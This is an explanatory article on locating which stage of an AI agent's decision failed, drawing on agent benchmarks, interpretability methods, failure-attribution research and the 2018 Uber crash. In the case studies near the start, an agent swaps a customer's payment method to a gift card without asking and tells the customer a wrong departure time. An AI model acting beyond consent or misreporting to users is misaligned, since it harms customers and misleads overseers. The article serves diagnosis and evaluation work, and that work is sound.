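# Finding which stage of an AI agent's decision failed

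## What are the stages of an agent's decision?

An AI agent is a system that observes an environment, chooses actions over several steps and receives results. Many agents are built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text. A surrounding program turns some of that text into actions, such as searching a database or paying for a ticket. Each decision has several stages, in which the agent has to interpret its situation, weigh its options, pick one, judge the result and adjust. A fault at any stage can lead to the same wrong action, and the right repair depends on which stage failed.

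In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and searched the logs for serious mistakes. On a benchmark that simulates an airline's customer-service desk, an agent built on the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the customer's return flight started in Seattle, then booked a round trip between New York's JFK airport and San Francisco.

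Setting aside the remark about Seattle, that booking could have several causes. The agent may have had wrong or incomplete information. It may have thought San Francisco was the customer's last stop, or its search may never have returned a flight out of Seattle. Better input would fix either problem. Or the agent may have had the right information but weighed it badly. If the San Francisco itinerary was $80 cheaper, for example, the agent may have put that saving above the customer's need to leave from the city they would actually be in. More searching wouldn't help in that case; somebody would have to change the instructions or the training that set the agent's priorities. Or the agent may have ranked the Seattle flight first but still entered SFO on the booking form, perhaps because most round trips return from the city where the outbound flight landed. A short piece of code that compares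 the form with the plan would catch that error.

The other two causes occur earlier. Suppose the agent had booked the Seattle flight correctly a minute before, but misread the confirmation as an error message and looked for a substitute. Then it misjudged a result, and the fix is a better check on what the booking system returns. Or suppose a session last month left a note in the agent's memory, "flies home from San Francisco", which was true of that one trip. Then somebody has to delete the note, and probably also change the rule by which the agent writes notes.

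In the real case, the remark about Seattle makes it seem most likely that the error happened between the plan and the form. This isn't certain, because what an agent writes about its situation may not match the process that produced the booking.

Recorded failures differ in this way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined airline runs that had received full marks on the benchmark. In one, an agent built on Kimi-K2-Thinking had to find a customer's Philadelphia–LaGuardia reservation among five. It opened three, mistook a Newark–Orlando booking for the right one, and transferred the customer to a human because of this wrong picture. In another run, the same model reasoned correctly about a 23:00 departure but told the customer it was at 5:00 PM. Later in that run, the booking system rejected the payment method the customer had asked for, and the agent switched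 to a gift card without asking. This last failure is harder to place, because the agent may have put finishing the task above the rule about consent, or its picture at that moment may not have included the rule.

### The five processes

The division into five comes from research on the brain. Rangel, Camerer and Montague (2008), in *Neuroeconomics*, proposed it as a shared vocabulary for economists, psychologists and neuroscientists who study how animals choose. They drew it from existing models of choice, most of which assume, sometimes implicitly, that all five processes take place.

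In the representation stage, the animal identifies its situation and the actions it could take, including how hungry it is, how great the threat is, and whether there is prey to chase. In valuation, it estimates how much each possible action is worth in that situation. These estimates are useful only if they predict the benefit the action will really bring. In action selection, the animal compares the values and chooses an action. In outcome evaluation, which follows the action, it assesses how desirable the result was. In learning, it adjusts how it will make future decisions. This can change any of the processes that led to the choice: which actions it considers, how it values them, or how it compares them.

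Valuation forecasts how good an option will be, and outcome evaluation measures how good it turned out to be. The two are easy to confuse because both assign a value to something. If a diner expects a great deal of a dish and finds it dull, the forecast was wrong but the measurement was fine. Rangel and colleagues predicted from this distinction that the brain must carry separate value signals at the time of choice and at the time of the outcome.

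They also wrote that the categories are useful concepts but not rigid ones, and that it was an open question how well the categories match what brains compute. In particular, nobody knew whether valuation has to come before action selection or whether the two run in parallel. Little was known about how a brain decides which actions to consider, or how it compares their values. Valuation itself may consist of several systems that sometimes conflict, including habit and goal-directed choice.

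If valuing and choosing happen in parallel, there may be no moment when the agent has finished valuing its options but has not begun to choose. This matters for diagnosis because "the agent valued the options correctly and then chose wrongly" sounds like a report of two events in order. It is safer to define a stage by the question it answers than by where or when it happens.

### The stages in a reinforcement-learning agent

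Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions and giving it numerical rewards. Rangel and colleagues used it as a model of how animals learn habits, and it is the setting in which the five processes are easiest to point at. The agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The value of taking $a$ in $s$ and following the policy from then on is the expected sum of all later rewards,

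$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\,\right]$$

where $\gamma$, normally between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The agent doesn't have these values and must estimate them. In the method called Q-learning, it compares its estimate $\hat{Q}$ with what happened after each action:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat{Q}(s_{t+1},a')-\hat{Q}(s_t,a_t)$$

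The agent then adds a fraction $\eta$ of the prediction error $\delta_t$ to the old estimate. For example, suppose an action with an estimated value of 10 brings a reward of 4 and leads to a state whose best action has an estimated value of 5. With $\gamma=0.9$, the error is $4+4.5-10=-1.5$, so the estimate was too high. With $\eta=0.1$, it drops to 9.85.

Each stage and each kind of fault corresponds to a part of this arithmetic. The state $s$ is the representation; if two different situations look the same to the agent, it will learn one value for both. $\hat{Q}$ is the valuation. Action selection is the rule that uses these estimates to pick an action, usually the one with the highest value. The reward $r$ is the outcome evaluation, and the update is learning.

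The comparison between animals and AI agents is weakest at the reward. An animal has to work out for itself how good a result was, whereas an agent usually receives a number from a reward function that its designer wrote. The airline benchmark, for example, gave the full reward to the run in which the customer heard the wrong departure time, because the final state of the database was correct. An agent trained on that reward would be learning from a bad judgement it hadn't made itself.

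Larger agents use neural networks to do the estimating. An encoder turns the raw observation, such as a camera image, into an internal list of numbers, and later layers compute values or actions from that list. A Q-learning agent doesn't need a separate network for its policy, since a line of code can pick the action with the highest value. Actor-critic agents have both a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic). The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a common design in which both share one network with two output heads, one giving a single number for the value and the other a vector for the policy.

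The designer can give the actor and critic a shared network or separate ones, and this choice affects what each learns to represent. Garcin and McInroe (2025) compared the two designs in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. With separate networks, the actor's representation focused on information relevant to the action, and the critic's on value and how the environment changes.

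Even a clean split between stages can mislead. In a standard actor-critic agent, the critic helps train the actor, but the trained actor chooses actions without using the critic's value estimates. A developer who inspects the critic therefore sees a real valuation, but not one the actor used when choosing the action.

### The stages in an LLM agent

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an agent relies on a surrounding program to carry information between calls. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which classifies agents by their components, describes how this works. The program assembles a prompt from working memory, which holds the current observations, goals and intermediate reasoning. It then calls the model, parses the output into an action, executes the action and puts the result into working memory for the next round.

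In each round, the framework allows for three sub-steps before the agent acts on the outside world: proposing candidate actions, evaluating them, and selecting one. This looks very close to valuation followed by action selection. But few of the agents it classifies have all three sub-steps. Of five well-known examples, only Tree of Thoughts does. SayCan, which controls a robot, scores a fixed list of actions. ReAct, Voyager and Generative Agents have only a proposal step. A ReAct agent writes some reasoning and then an action, and no component assigns a value to the alternatives. If it prefers one flight to another, the preference is implicit in how the network turns the prompt into text.

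| Stage | Reinforcement-learning agent | LLM agent | Separate part in an LLM agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Encoder and its output | Text in the context, plus the state the network infers from it | The context is; the inferred state is inside the network |
| Valuation | Value function | Implicit preferences, or an explicit scoring call in a few designs | Usually not |
| Action selection | Policy, or a rule that takes the highest value | The tool call that the network writes | Only the code that parses and executes the call |
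| Outcome evaluation | Reward | Checking of tool results, error messages or tests | Only if the designer adds a checker |
| Learning | Weight update | Notes in memory, or fine-tuning (further training of the weights) | Yes |

Other people's lists of components also tend to omit valuation as a separate component. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) divides an LLM agent into perception, memory, reasoning, action, and evaluation of results. Its reasoning component is a single function from the history and the current observation to an action, so it doesn't separate valuing from choosing. The failure categories in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) include missing context, wrong context and "action mismatch", meaning an action that contradicts the agent's own reasoning. None of them covers a wrong valuation based on a correct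 understanding of the situation. The closest is probably the category for not following instructions.

A developer can correct a wrong airport in the context, or a wrong note in memory, and run the agent again. Nobody can isolate the preference for cheap flights in the weights and change it in the same way, and researchers disagree about whether a trained network keeps such functions separate at all. Separate calls can also use the same network. If one model both proposes the flights and scores them, it may misread the customer's message the same way both times.

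What these agents learn often becomes input to their later decisions. Reflexion, another early LLM agent, reviews its failed attempts, stores conclusions such as that a kitchen has no dishwasher, and adds them to later prompts. A false conclusion would be a learning error when the agent stores it and a representation error whenever a later prompt includes it.

### Traces, activations and three ways to use them

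Evidence about a failed decision comes from what the agent did and from the numbers inside its network.

A trace records, in order, the observations, messages, reasoning text and actions in one run of an agent. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) writes the history after $t$ steps as $h_t=(x,a_1,o_1,\dots,a_t,o_t)$, where $x$ is the starting input, each $a$ is an action and each $o$ is the observation that came back. Engineers often divide a trace into spans, and *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) gives single model calls and tool calls as examples. Neither steps nor spans match the stages of a decision, since one model call can take in the search results, compare the flights and fill in the form.

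How much the trace contains also matters. Cao and colleagues point out that an ordinary log lists the tools the agent called and their parameters, but not whether its messages agreed with the data it had retrieved. Such a log doesn't show the 5:00 PM departure, because every tool call was correct by the end.

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input. An LLM handles text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, it carries a long list of numbers through its layers, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this list the residual stream. Researchers can record it at any layer and any token if they have the model's weights.

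A probe is a small model that learns to read a chosen quantity from activations. Aghzal and colleagues studied a web agent that ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 28 layers. At every step they gave the agent a list of the actions that the web page allowed, but in 32.6% of 2,071 steps it produced an action that wasn't on the list, typically one involving a search box that the page didn't have. They trained probes to tell these invented actions from valid ones. A probe that read layer 18 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, reached an AUC of 0.80. Given one invented and one valid action at random, it scores the invented one higher 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

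Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. In a standard example, the model completes one sentence about the Eiffel Tower and another about the Colosseum. If copying activations at one spot from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", that spot carries information the answer depends on. A common variant adds random noise to part of the input, then restores the original activations a piece at a time to find which piece brings back the original answer.

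Steering adds a chosen direction $v$, scaled by $\alpha$, to the activations $h$, giving $h' = h+\alpha v$. The direction often comes from a probe.

A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from the network's activations, but not that the network uses it. If the prompt contains the word "Seattle", a probe can very likely recover "Seattle" from nearby activations, and could do so even if the network never used that information to fill in the booking form. To show that the network uses the information, a researcher has to change it and see the booking change as a result.

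Aghzal and colleagues took that further step by steering along a probe's direction. This corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones, so the direction does affect what the agent does. Much of the effect disappeared when they presented the list of actions as numbered text instead of JSON, a structured data format. The direction apparently reflected the layout of the list as well as whatever leads the agent to invent actions. Attempts to trace the failure to particular components did far worse, repairing at most 8.9% of cases. Steering may also work by a route that the network doesn't normally take, so its success is decent evidence that the direction can influence the agent but rather poor evidence of how the agent reached its original decision.

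An intervention may change nothing because the network doesn't use the information, or because it has a second copy. When Aghzal and colleagues scrambled the list of actions with noise, the agent's choice changed only where the list was its sole source. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element earlier in the run, and it recovered the element from its history.

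## What does it mean for a failure to arise at one stage?

A developer who asks where an agent failed may want to know where the first mistake occurred, which part handled its input poorly, or which repair would help most. These questions can have three different answers.

The flight agent made its first mistake last month, when it stored the note "flies home from San Francisco" in memory, treating a fact about one trip as a habit. If the customer's new message names no airport, the agent's search, ranking and form filling may all be sensible given that note. The best repair may not involve changing memory. If the agent asked the customer to confirm the airport before paying, it would catch this error as well as wrong airports from other sources.

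Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent LLM systems. In 44 of them, a check approved something it should have rejected. These 44 runs first went wrong through different mistakes: a wrong decision in 16, an invented fact in 16, a garbled handoff between agents in 6, a misread observation in 4 and faulty instructions in 2. To improve the checker, a developer would need to know whether it should look up the source of a claim, recheck the web page, or compare the task with the user's request.

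Wang and colleagues also considered a common repair, which is to restore the agent's state to just before the first mistake and let it try again. They used an LLM to judge from the traces whether this would have been enough, and did not rerun the agents to test its judgements. The LLM judged that the repair would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, it judged that the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the mistake.

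Judging a stage by its own work requires asking whether a competent replacement would have done better with the same input. But finding the best repair requires looking at the final result, which also depends on every later stage.

### The decisive error and the point of no return

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the step that decides a failure by what would happen if somebody corrected it. Write $Z(\tau)=1$ if a run $\tau$ fails and $Z(\tau)=0$ if it succeeds. Take a failed run, replace the mistaken action at step $t$ with a correct one, leave everything before it alone, and call the result $\tau^{(t)}$. If several corrections would save the run, the earliest one counts:

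$$t_{\text{fix}}=\min\{\,t : Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}$$

The mistake at $t_{\text{fix}}$ is the decisive error: the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the moment when failure became inevitable. Write $\tau_{\le t}$ for the run up to and including step $t$, and $\tau_{\le t}\oplus\tau'$ for that beginning followed by some continuation $\tau'$. Then

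$$t_{\text{lost}}=\min\{\,t : Z(\tau_{\le t}\oplus\tau')=1 \text{ for every feasible } \tau'\,\}$$

Suppose the flight agent has to book a customer's trip home from Seattle, and the customer has only enough credit for one nonrefundable ticket. At step 3 the agent writes "San Francisco" as the departure city in its plan. At steps 4 to 6 it searches for flights from San Francisco, picks one and fills in the form. At step 7 the booking page shows the itinerary again, and the agent approves it and pays. At step 8 it tells the customer the trip is booked.

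The decisive error is at step 3, because with the right airport in the plan the other steps would have been correct. Correcting step 7 would also have saved the run, but step 3 is the earliest step where a correction would have done so. The point of no return is step 7, because the run was recoverable until the agent paid. Step 3 is a representation error, while step 7 is closer to a failure of outcome evaluation, since the agent misjudged what its earlier steps had produced. A developer looking for the decisive error would improve how the agent reads messages, and one looking for the point of no return would add a check before payment.

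Both definitions leave unclear what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this removes all the later mistakes too, so the first mistake in a run will nearly always count as decisive, even if the agent noticed and repaired it. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the same definition but let the run continue from the corrected step. A correction then counts only if this agent would have completed the rest of the task successfully. This version is more useful to developers because they can test it.

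Chen and colleagues' definition leaves it unclear what counts as "feasible". If the word covers anything an agent could conceivably do, most runs stay recoverable until the agent stops. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, checked 596 failed customer-service runs for a database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final state. They found one in only 66 runs (11%). In the others, the agent stopped while the goal was still within reach, often by handing the customer to a human. Such a run has no point of no return before its end, so an annotator's choice of step is a matter of convention. The count of 66 may itself be too high, because some other sequence of actions might have undone the damage.

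Chen and colleagues partly avoid this by considering whose job it was to recover. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent, whose task is to check facts, lets it through, they attribute the failure to the checker. This doesn't strictly follow from their formula, since a third agent might still have noticed. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) uses the opposite rule, attributing the failure to the step that introduced the error even if a later check missed it. *SearchAuditor* (2026) likewise tells labellers to mark the step where the wrong path was set, "not the last chance to fix it". No experiment could settle this disagreement, because it's about responsibility. Identifying the earlier step helps more with preventing errors, and identifying the later one helps more with catching them.

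People also apply the same definition differently. Wang and colleagues compared the first mistake they had found in each of 88 runs with the decisive step that Zhang's team had labelled by hand. The two matched in 40 runs. In 37, the first mistake came earlier, usually because the plan already contained a wrong assumption and the labelled step only acted on it. In 11, it came later, mostly because the agents had repaired the labelled error and then failed for another reason.

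### Reruns of a random agent

LLM agents usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on another from the same point. A single successful rerun after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the correction helped. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time when it resumes from step 3 without a correction, a useless correction will appear to work in about one rerun out of five.

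Trying many corrections makes this worse. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step as responsible if at least one of several proposed replacements turns the failure into a success. If five replacements are useless but each has a 20% chance of succeeding by luck, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.8^5$, or 67%.

What a developer needs is a difference between two success rates, one from reruns with the correction and one from reruns without it:

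$$\Delta_t=P(\text{success}\mid t\text{ corrected})-P(\text{success}\mid t\text{ left as it was})$$

Smaller differences take more reruns to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 1,600 reruns of each kind. A rise from 50% to 90% requires about 20 of each.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does not require a known correct action. It reruns the agent many times from a chosen step, letting it decide again there, and reports the change in the failure rate with a confidence interval. However, if the flight agent restarts from step 2, where it only greeted the customer, it also gets a second try at step 3, so the greeting will seem to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which deciding again still makes a clear difference, and calls it the point of commitment.

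In the flight example, the point of commitment is step 7 if the agent sometimes notices the wrong airport on the booking page. If it practically never does, and steps 4 to 6 always follow the plan, the point of commitment moves back to step 3. This rule resembles the point of no return, but it depends on what this agent tends to do rather than on everything it could do. Shah has validated it only on small artificial processes in which he had planted the cause.

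Reruns also have to start from the same state as the original, and a saved copy of that state can be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, then restored each one and compared the new run with the original. The runs diverged for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the position in the random-number sequence, and adding it removed every difference. The restored copies had all agreed with one another, so comparing them only with each other would have missed the problem.

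A fixed script, not an LLM, chose the actions in this test, and the final grade never changed. Nobody knows yet how much such divergence affects conclusions about real agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also point out that an error may have changed the world as well as the agent's record of it, and this clearly does matter. If someone corrects the airport in the flight agent's history after step 7, the San Francisco ticket is still paid for. The agent then faces a past and present that could never have occurred together.

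### When two stages fail together

Corrections can also depend on each other. Suppose a developer can repair an agent's representation, for example by putting a correct summary of the situation in its prompt, and its action selection, by making the final tool call match the option it preferred. Many reruns give these success rates:

| Repair | Success rate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | – |
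| Representation only | 55% | 5 |
| Action selection only | 60% | 10 |
| Both | 90% | 40 |

Making both repairs gains 40 points, but someone who tested only one repair at a time would expect at most about 15 and might well give up on the agent.

This can happen when many runs contain both faults. If only the representation is repaired, the agent knows the right airport but still enters the wrong one. If only action selection is repaired, the agent correctly books the flight it chose, but it chose that flight using a mistaken representation. In the simplest case, out of 100 runs, 50 succeed without any repair, 5 need only the first repair, 10 need only the second, 25 need both, and 10 fail even with both.

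The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among those who contributed to it. One adds the repairs one after another, in every possible order, and averages what each adds. If representation comes first, it adds 5 points, and action selection then adds 35. If action selection comes first, it adds 10, and representation then adds 30. So the shares are

$$\phi_{\text{rep}}=\frac{5+30}{2}=17.5,\qquad \phi_{\text{sel}}=\frac{10+35}{2}=22.5$$

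and they add up to 40. Each share is the repair's own gain plus half of the 25 points that need both.

Repairing action selection brings 10 points on its own and 35 after the other repair, so its share of 22.5 isn't the gain to expect from that repair. The share also doesn't mean that action selection caused 56% of the failures or that it went wrong first. The equal split of the 25 points is a choice about fairness, and nothing in those runs makes one fault more responsible than the other. The shares would also change with a better repair, or if the developer added a third stage to the list. The four success rates are more useful than the two shares for deciding what to do next.

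Even the four rates don't determine which repairs each run needed. The same numbers would result if 30 runs needed both repairs, 5 needed only the action selection repair, and 5 could be fixed by either one. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to apply all the repairs to the same failed runs and check the results for each run separately.

The idea of a decisive error doesn't fit well with runs that need both repairs. If the agent carries on as it normally would after a correction, no single correction saves the run, so it has no decisive error. If we assume that everything after the correction goes right, the decisive error is the representation error, because it came first. Such runs aren't rare. Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs, though in 8 of these it was in the surrounding program.

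Repairing one step at a time can also overstate how much each step contributes to a failure. Shah tested a process that fails only if two steps both go wrong. Each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the process decides it again. Starting from a failed run, deciding either step again lowers the chance of failure from 100% to 30%, a drop of 70 points. Deciding both again lowers it to 9%, a drop of 91 points, which is less than the 140 points the two single drops add up to. Shah's estimates of the Shapley shares were about right, at 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and close to zero for a third step that had no effect.

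### Correcting one part at a time

A component fix replaces one part's output with a corrected one and reruns everything after it. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) is an early study of this kind. It examines a three-part system that writes captions for photographs. A visual detector lists words for what is in the image. A language model, which does not receive the image, turns the words into 500 likely captions. A reranker compares these with the image and chooses one.

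Nushi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to simulate improved versions of each part. Workers corrected the detector's list of words while looking at the photograph. They removed the language model's captions that were badly written or made no sense, without seeing the photograph, because the model had no access to it either. They did the reranker's job by choosing the best of the system's top ten captions. Other workers then rated the final captions for 1,000 images.

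| Corrected part | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | 50% |

The system's designers had wrongly expected the detector to be the most valuable part to improve. The reranker had an advantage in this test because it comes last, so no later part could spoil the caption the workers chose. But its possible gains were limited, because only 80.8% of the images had a satisfactory caption among the top ten.

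Some errors arose from more than one part of the system. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the photograph. The detector had listed "blender" but with a low score, the language model had used the word in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence anyway. Better output from any of the three might have prevented the mistake. Nushi and colleagues call such parts entangled.

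In other cases a correct repair made the result worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers corrected the list, the language model gave a bear with glasses such a low probability that it produced a caption about a person. Correcting only the activities in the detector's lists also lowered the overall share of satisfactory captions, from 57.8% to 57.1%, partly because the language model produced phrases such as "a woman holding an office". Correcting only the objects raised it to 69.1%, more than the 68.0% from correcting both. A drop in the final score after a repair doesn't show that the repaired part was fine before, because a later part may have adapted to its mistakes.

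On average, though, the three parts hardly interacted. The gains from repairing each part alone add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 from repairing all three together. Entanglement mattered a lot for particular captions but little for the total, the reverse of the two-stage example.

The method needs a system with known parts that pass readable outputs to each other, and people who can tell what a correct output would be. It also assumes that information flows one way, but an LLM agent works in a loop, so a correction at one step can change every later decision. The workers' corrections simulate a nearly perfect part, which developers may not be able to build, so Nushi and colleagues suggest applying only some of them to estimate the effect of a more realistic improvement.

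Since 2025, researchers have applied similar interventions to LLM agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe about a dozen. In one, called DoVer, researchers edit a plan or a message at a saved step and let the agents continue. Another, ChainSWE, gives coding agents a series of bugs to fix in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one with a clean copy of the code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. In a third, researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user or a tool. Models corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was presented this way. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes another method, C3, for teams of agents, which keeps the history fixed and tries alternative messages from one member.

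Most of these experiments replace a step, a message or a piece of history rather than a stage. One model call can contain several stages, so replacing the whole call may rescue the run without showing which stage failed. A component fix can show which stage failed only if that stage produces an output that someone can edit, and valuation in an LLM agent usually doesn't produce one.

### The Tempe crash

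Self-driving cars have stages that engineers built on purpose, so it should be easier to say which one failed. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with experimental driving software from Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had computed. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

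| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the car's way | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Standing still, or moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
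| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software failed at the representation stage. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

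The late braking arose in action selection. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they had the software wait one second after detecting an emergency. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe. The software followed these rules correctly, but the rules were poorly judged because they gave a lot of weight to avoiding unnecessary braking.

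The last safeguard was a human operator in the driver's seat. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about six seconds until one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond.

The decisive error seems to lie in the representation, but it's hard to assign to one step. Correcting the first label, 5.6 seconds before impact, probably wouldn't have been enough, because the next label change would have erased the history again. Correct labels throughout might have been enough, since the software could predict a crossing for someone it had consistently tracked as a pedestrian.

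When the collision became unavoidable depends on how hard the car was allowed to brake. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. It needed about 27 metres to stop at the software's braking limit, but about 21 with the full braking that police measured on that road, ignoring the brakes' response time. So the software as Uber had designed it could no longer prevent the collision, but full braking might have. The operator's last chance to prevent it came earlier, because a person needs time to react, and she was looking down when it passed.

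Under Chen and colleagues' rule about whose job it was to recover, the failure belongs to the operator. The NTSB also named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing causes, and it noted that people are very bad at watching an automated system that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. If the record starts with that decision rather than 5.6 seconds before the crash, the decision may be the earliest mistake.

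Two simulations tested repairs. Uber ran a later version of its software on the same scene, and it recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. By then Uber had made several changes, including fixes for the lost tracking history and the missing expectation about crossing, so the result doesn't show which change was necessary. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off so that the two companies' systems wouldn't interfere with each other. With perfect sensors assumed, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of how the woman might have walked, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

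An attentive operator would probably also have prevented the collision. Any one of several repairs would probably have been enough for the car in Tempe, whereas the two-stage agent needed both repairs in many runs. Each repair, tested alone, would get nearly full credit for preventing the same death.

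## How reliably can the decisive error be found in an agent's recorded run?

An expert can take half an hour to find what went wrong in a long trace, so developers would like a model to do it. In automated failure attribution, a language model receives the trace of a failed run and names the agent and the step responsible. In tests from 2026, the best methods named the same step as human annotators in a little over half of short traces and about two fifths of long ones.

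Most researchers test their methods on Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025 along with their definition of the decisive error. It holds 184 failed runs in which several LLM agents worked together on questions that needed searching and reasoning. In 126 of them, labeled "algorithm-generated", a program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team of agents for each question. The other 58, labeled "hand-crafted", have longer traces and come mainly from Magentic-One, whose designers wrote a fixed set of roles by hand. Annotators discussed each run until they agreed on which agent made the decisive error, at which step, and why.

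Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method names the labelled step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it names the labelled agent, even if it picks the wrong step. Liao and colleagues report that random guessing finds the labelled step in 19% of short runs and 4% of long ones.

Papers report different average lengths for the long traces. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of 9 steps for the short traces and 29 for the long ones, while *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 8.7 and 51.6. Liao and colleagues grouped all 58 long traces by length, and their groups imply an average of at least 41 steps. The figure of 29 may be a count of language model calls rather than log entries, since Chen and colleagues report an average of 28.8 calls.

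### Prompting a model with the trace

Zheng and colleagues tested five commercial models by giving them the traces and asking for the failing step:

| Model | Step, short traces | Agent, short traces | Step, long traces | Agent, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 65% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 62% | 25% | 57% |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 67% | 36% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 46% | 62% | 39% | 79% |
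| Sonnet 5 | 43% | 57% | 29% | 68% |

The paper doesn't state how many traces were used, but the numbers can be inferred from the unrounded percentages, which all correspond to whole numbers of traces out of 63 for the short set and 28 for the long set. That is about half the benchmark, and the rest were probably used to train the probes described below.

With so few traces, small differences mean little. Opus 4.8 found the step in 11 of the 28 long traces, one more than Opus 5, and the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 24% to 58%. For GPT-5.6 Terra on the short traces, the interval is about 40% to 64%.

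Opus 5's 82% is a weaker result than it seems because it measures how often the model named the right agent. The model found the right step in only 10 of those 28 runs. A long trace has a handful of agents, each acting many times, so a method can name the right agent for the wrong reason. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, named the right agent in 17 of the 28 long traces and the right step in 2. *Diagnosing with Insights* leaves out agent accuracy because some agents act so often that guessing them scores well.

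### Probes and grafting

A model's activations might contain information about the decisive error even when the model's answer is wrong. To test this, Zheng and colleagues recorded activations from seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, at the last token of each step and at two places in every layer. They then trained linear probes to distinguish the step labelled as the decisive error from all the others. On a new trace, a probe scores every step, and the step with the highest score is its prediction.

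They then tried to get the models to use this information, with a method they call grafting. It works on attention heads, the parts of a network that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Using training traces, they picked up to five "locator" heads that tend to attend most to the labelled step, and up to five "writer" heads that contribute most to the step number the model prints. On a new trace, the locators vote for a step. The method then changes the output $z_i$ of each writer head:

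$$z_i \leftarrow z_i+\beta\,\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert v_i\rVert}\,v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction that most raises the score of the winning step number, $z$ is the combined output of the heads in that layer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the push. These are the ranges of step accuracy across the seven models:

| Method | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
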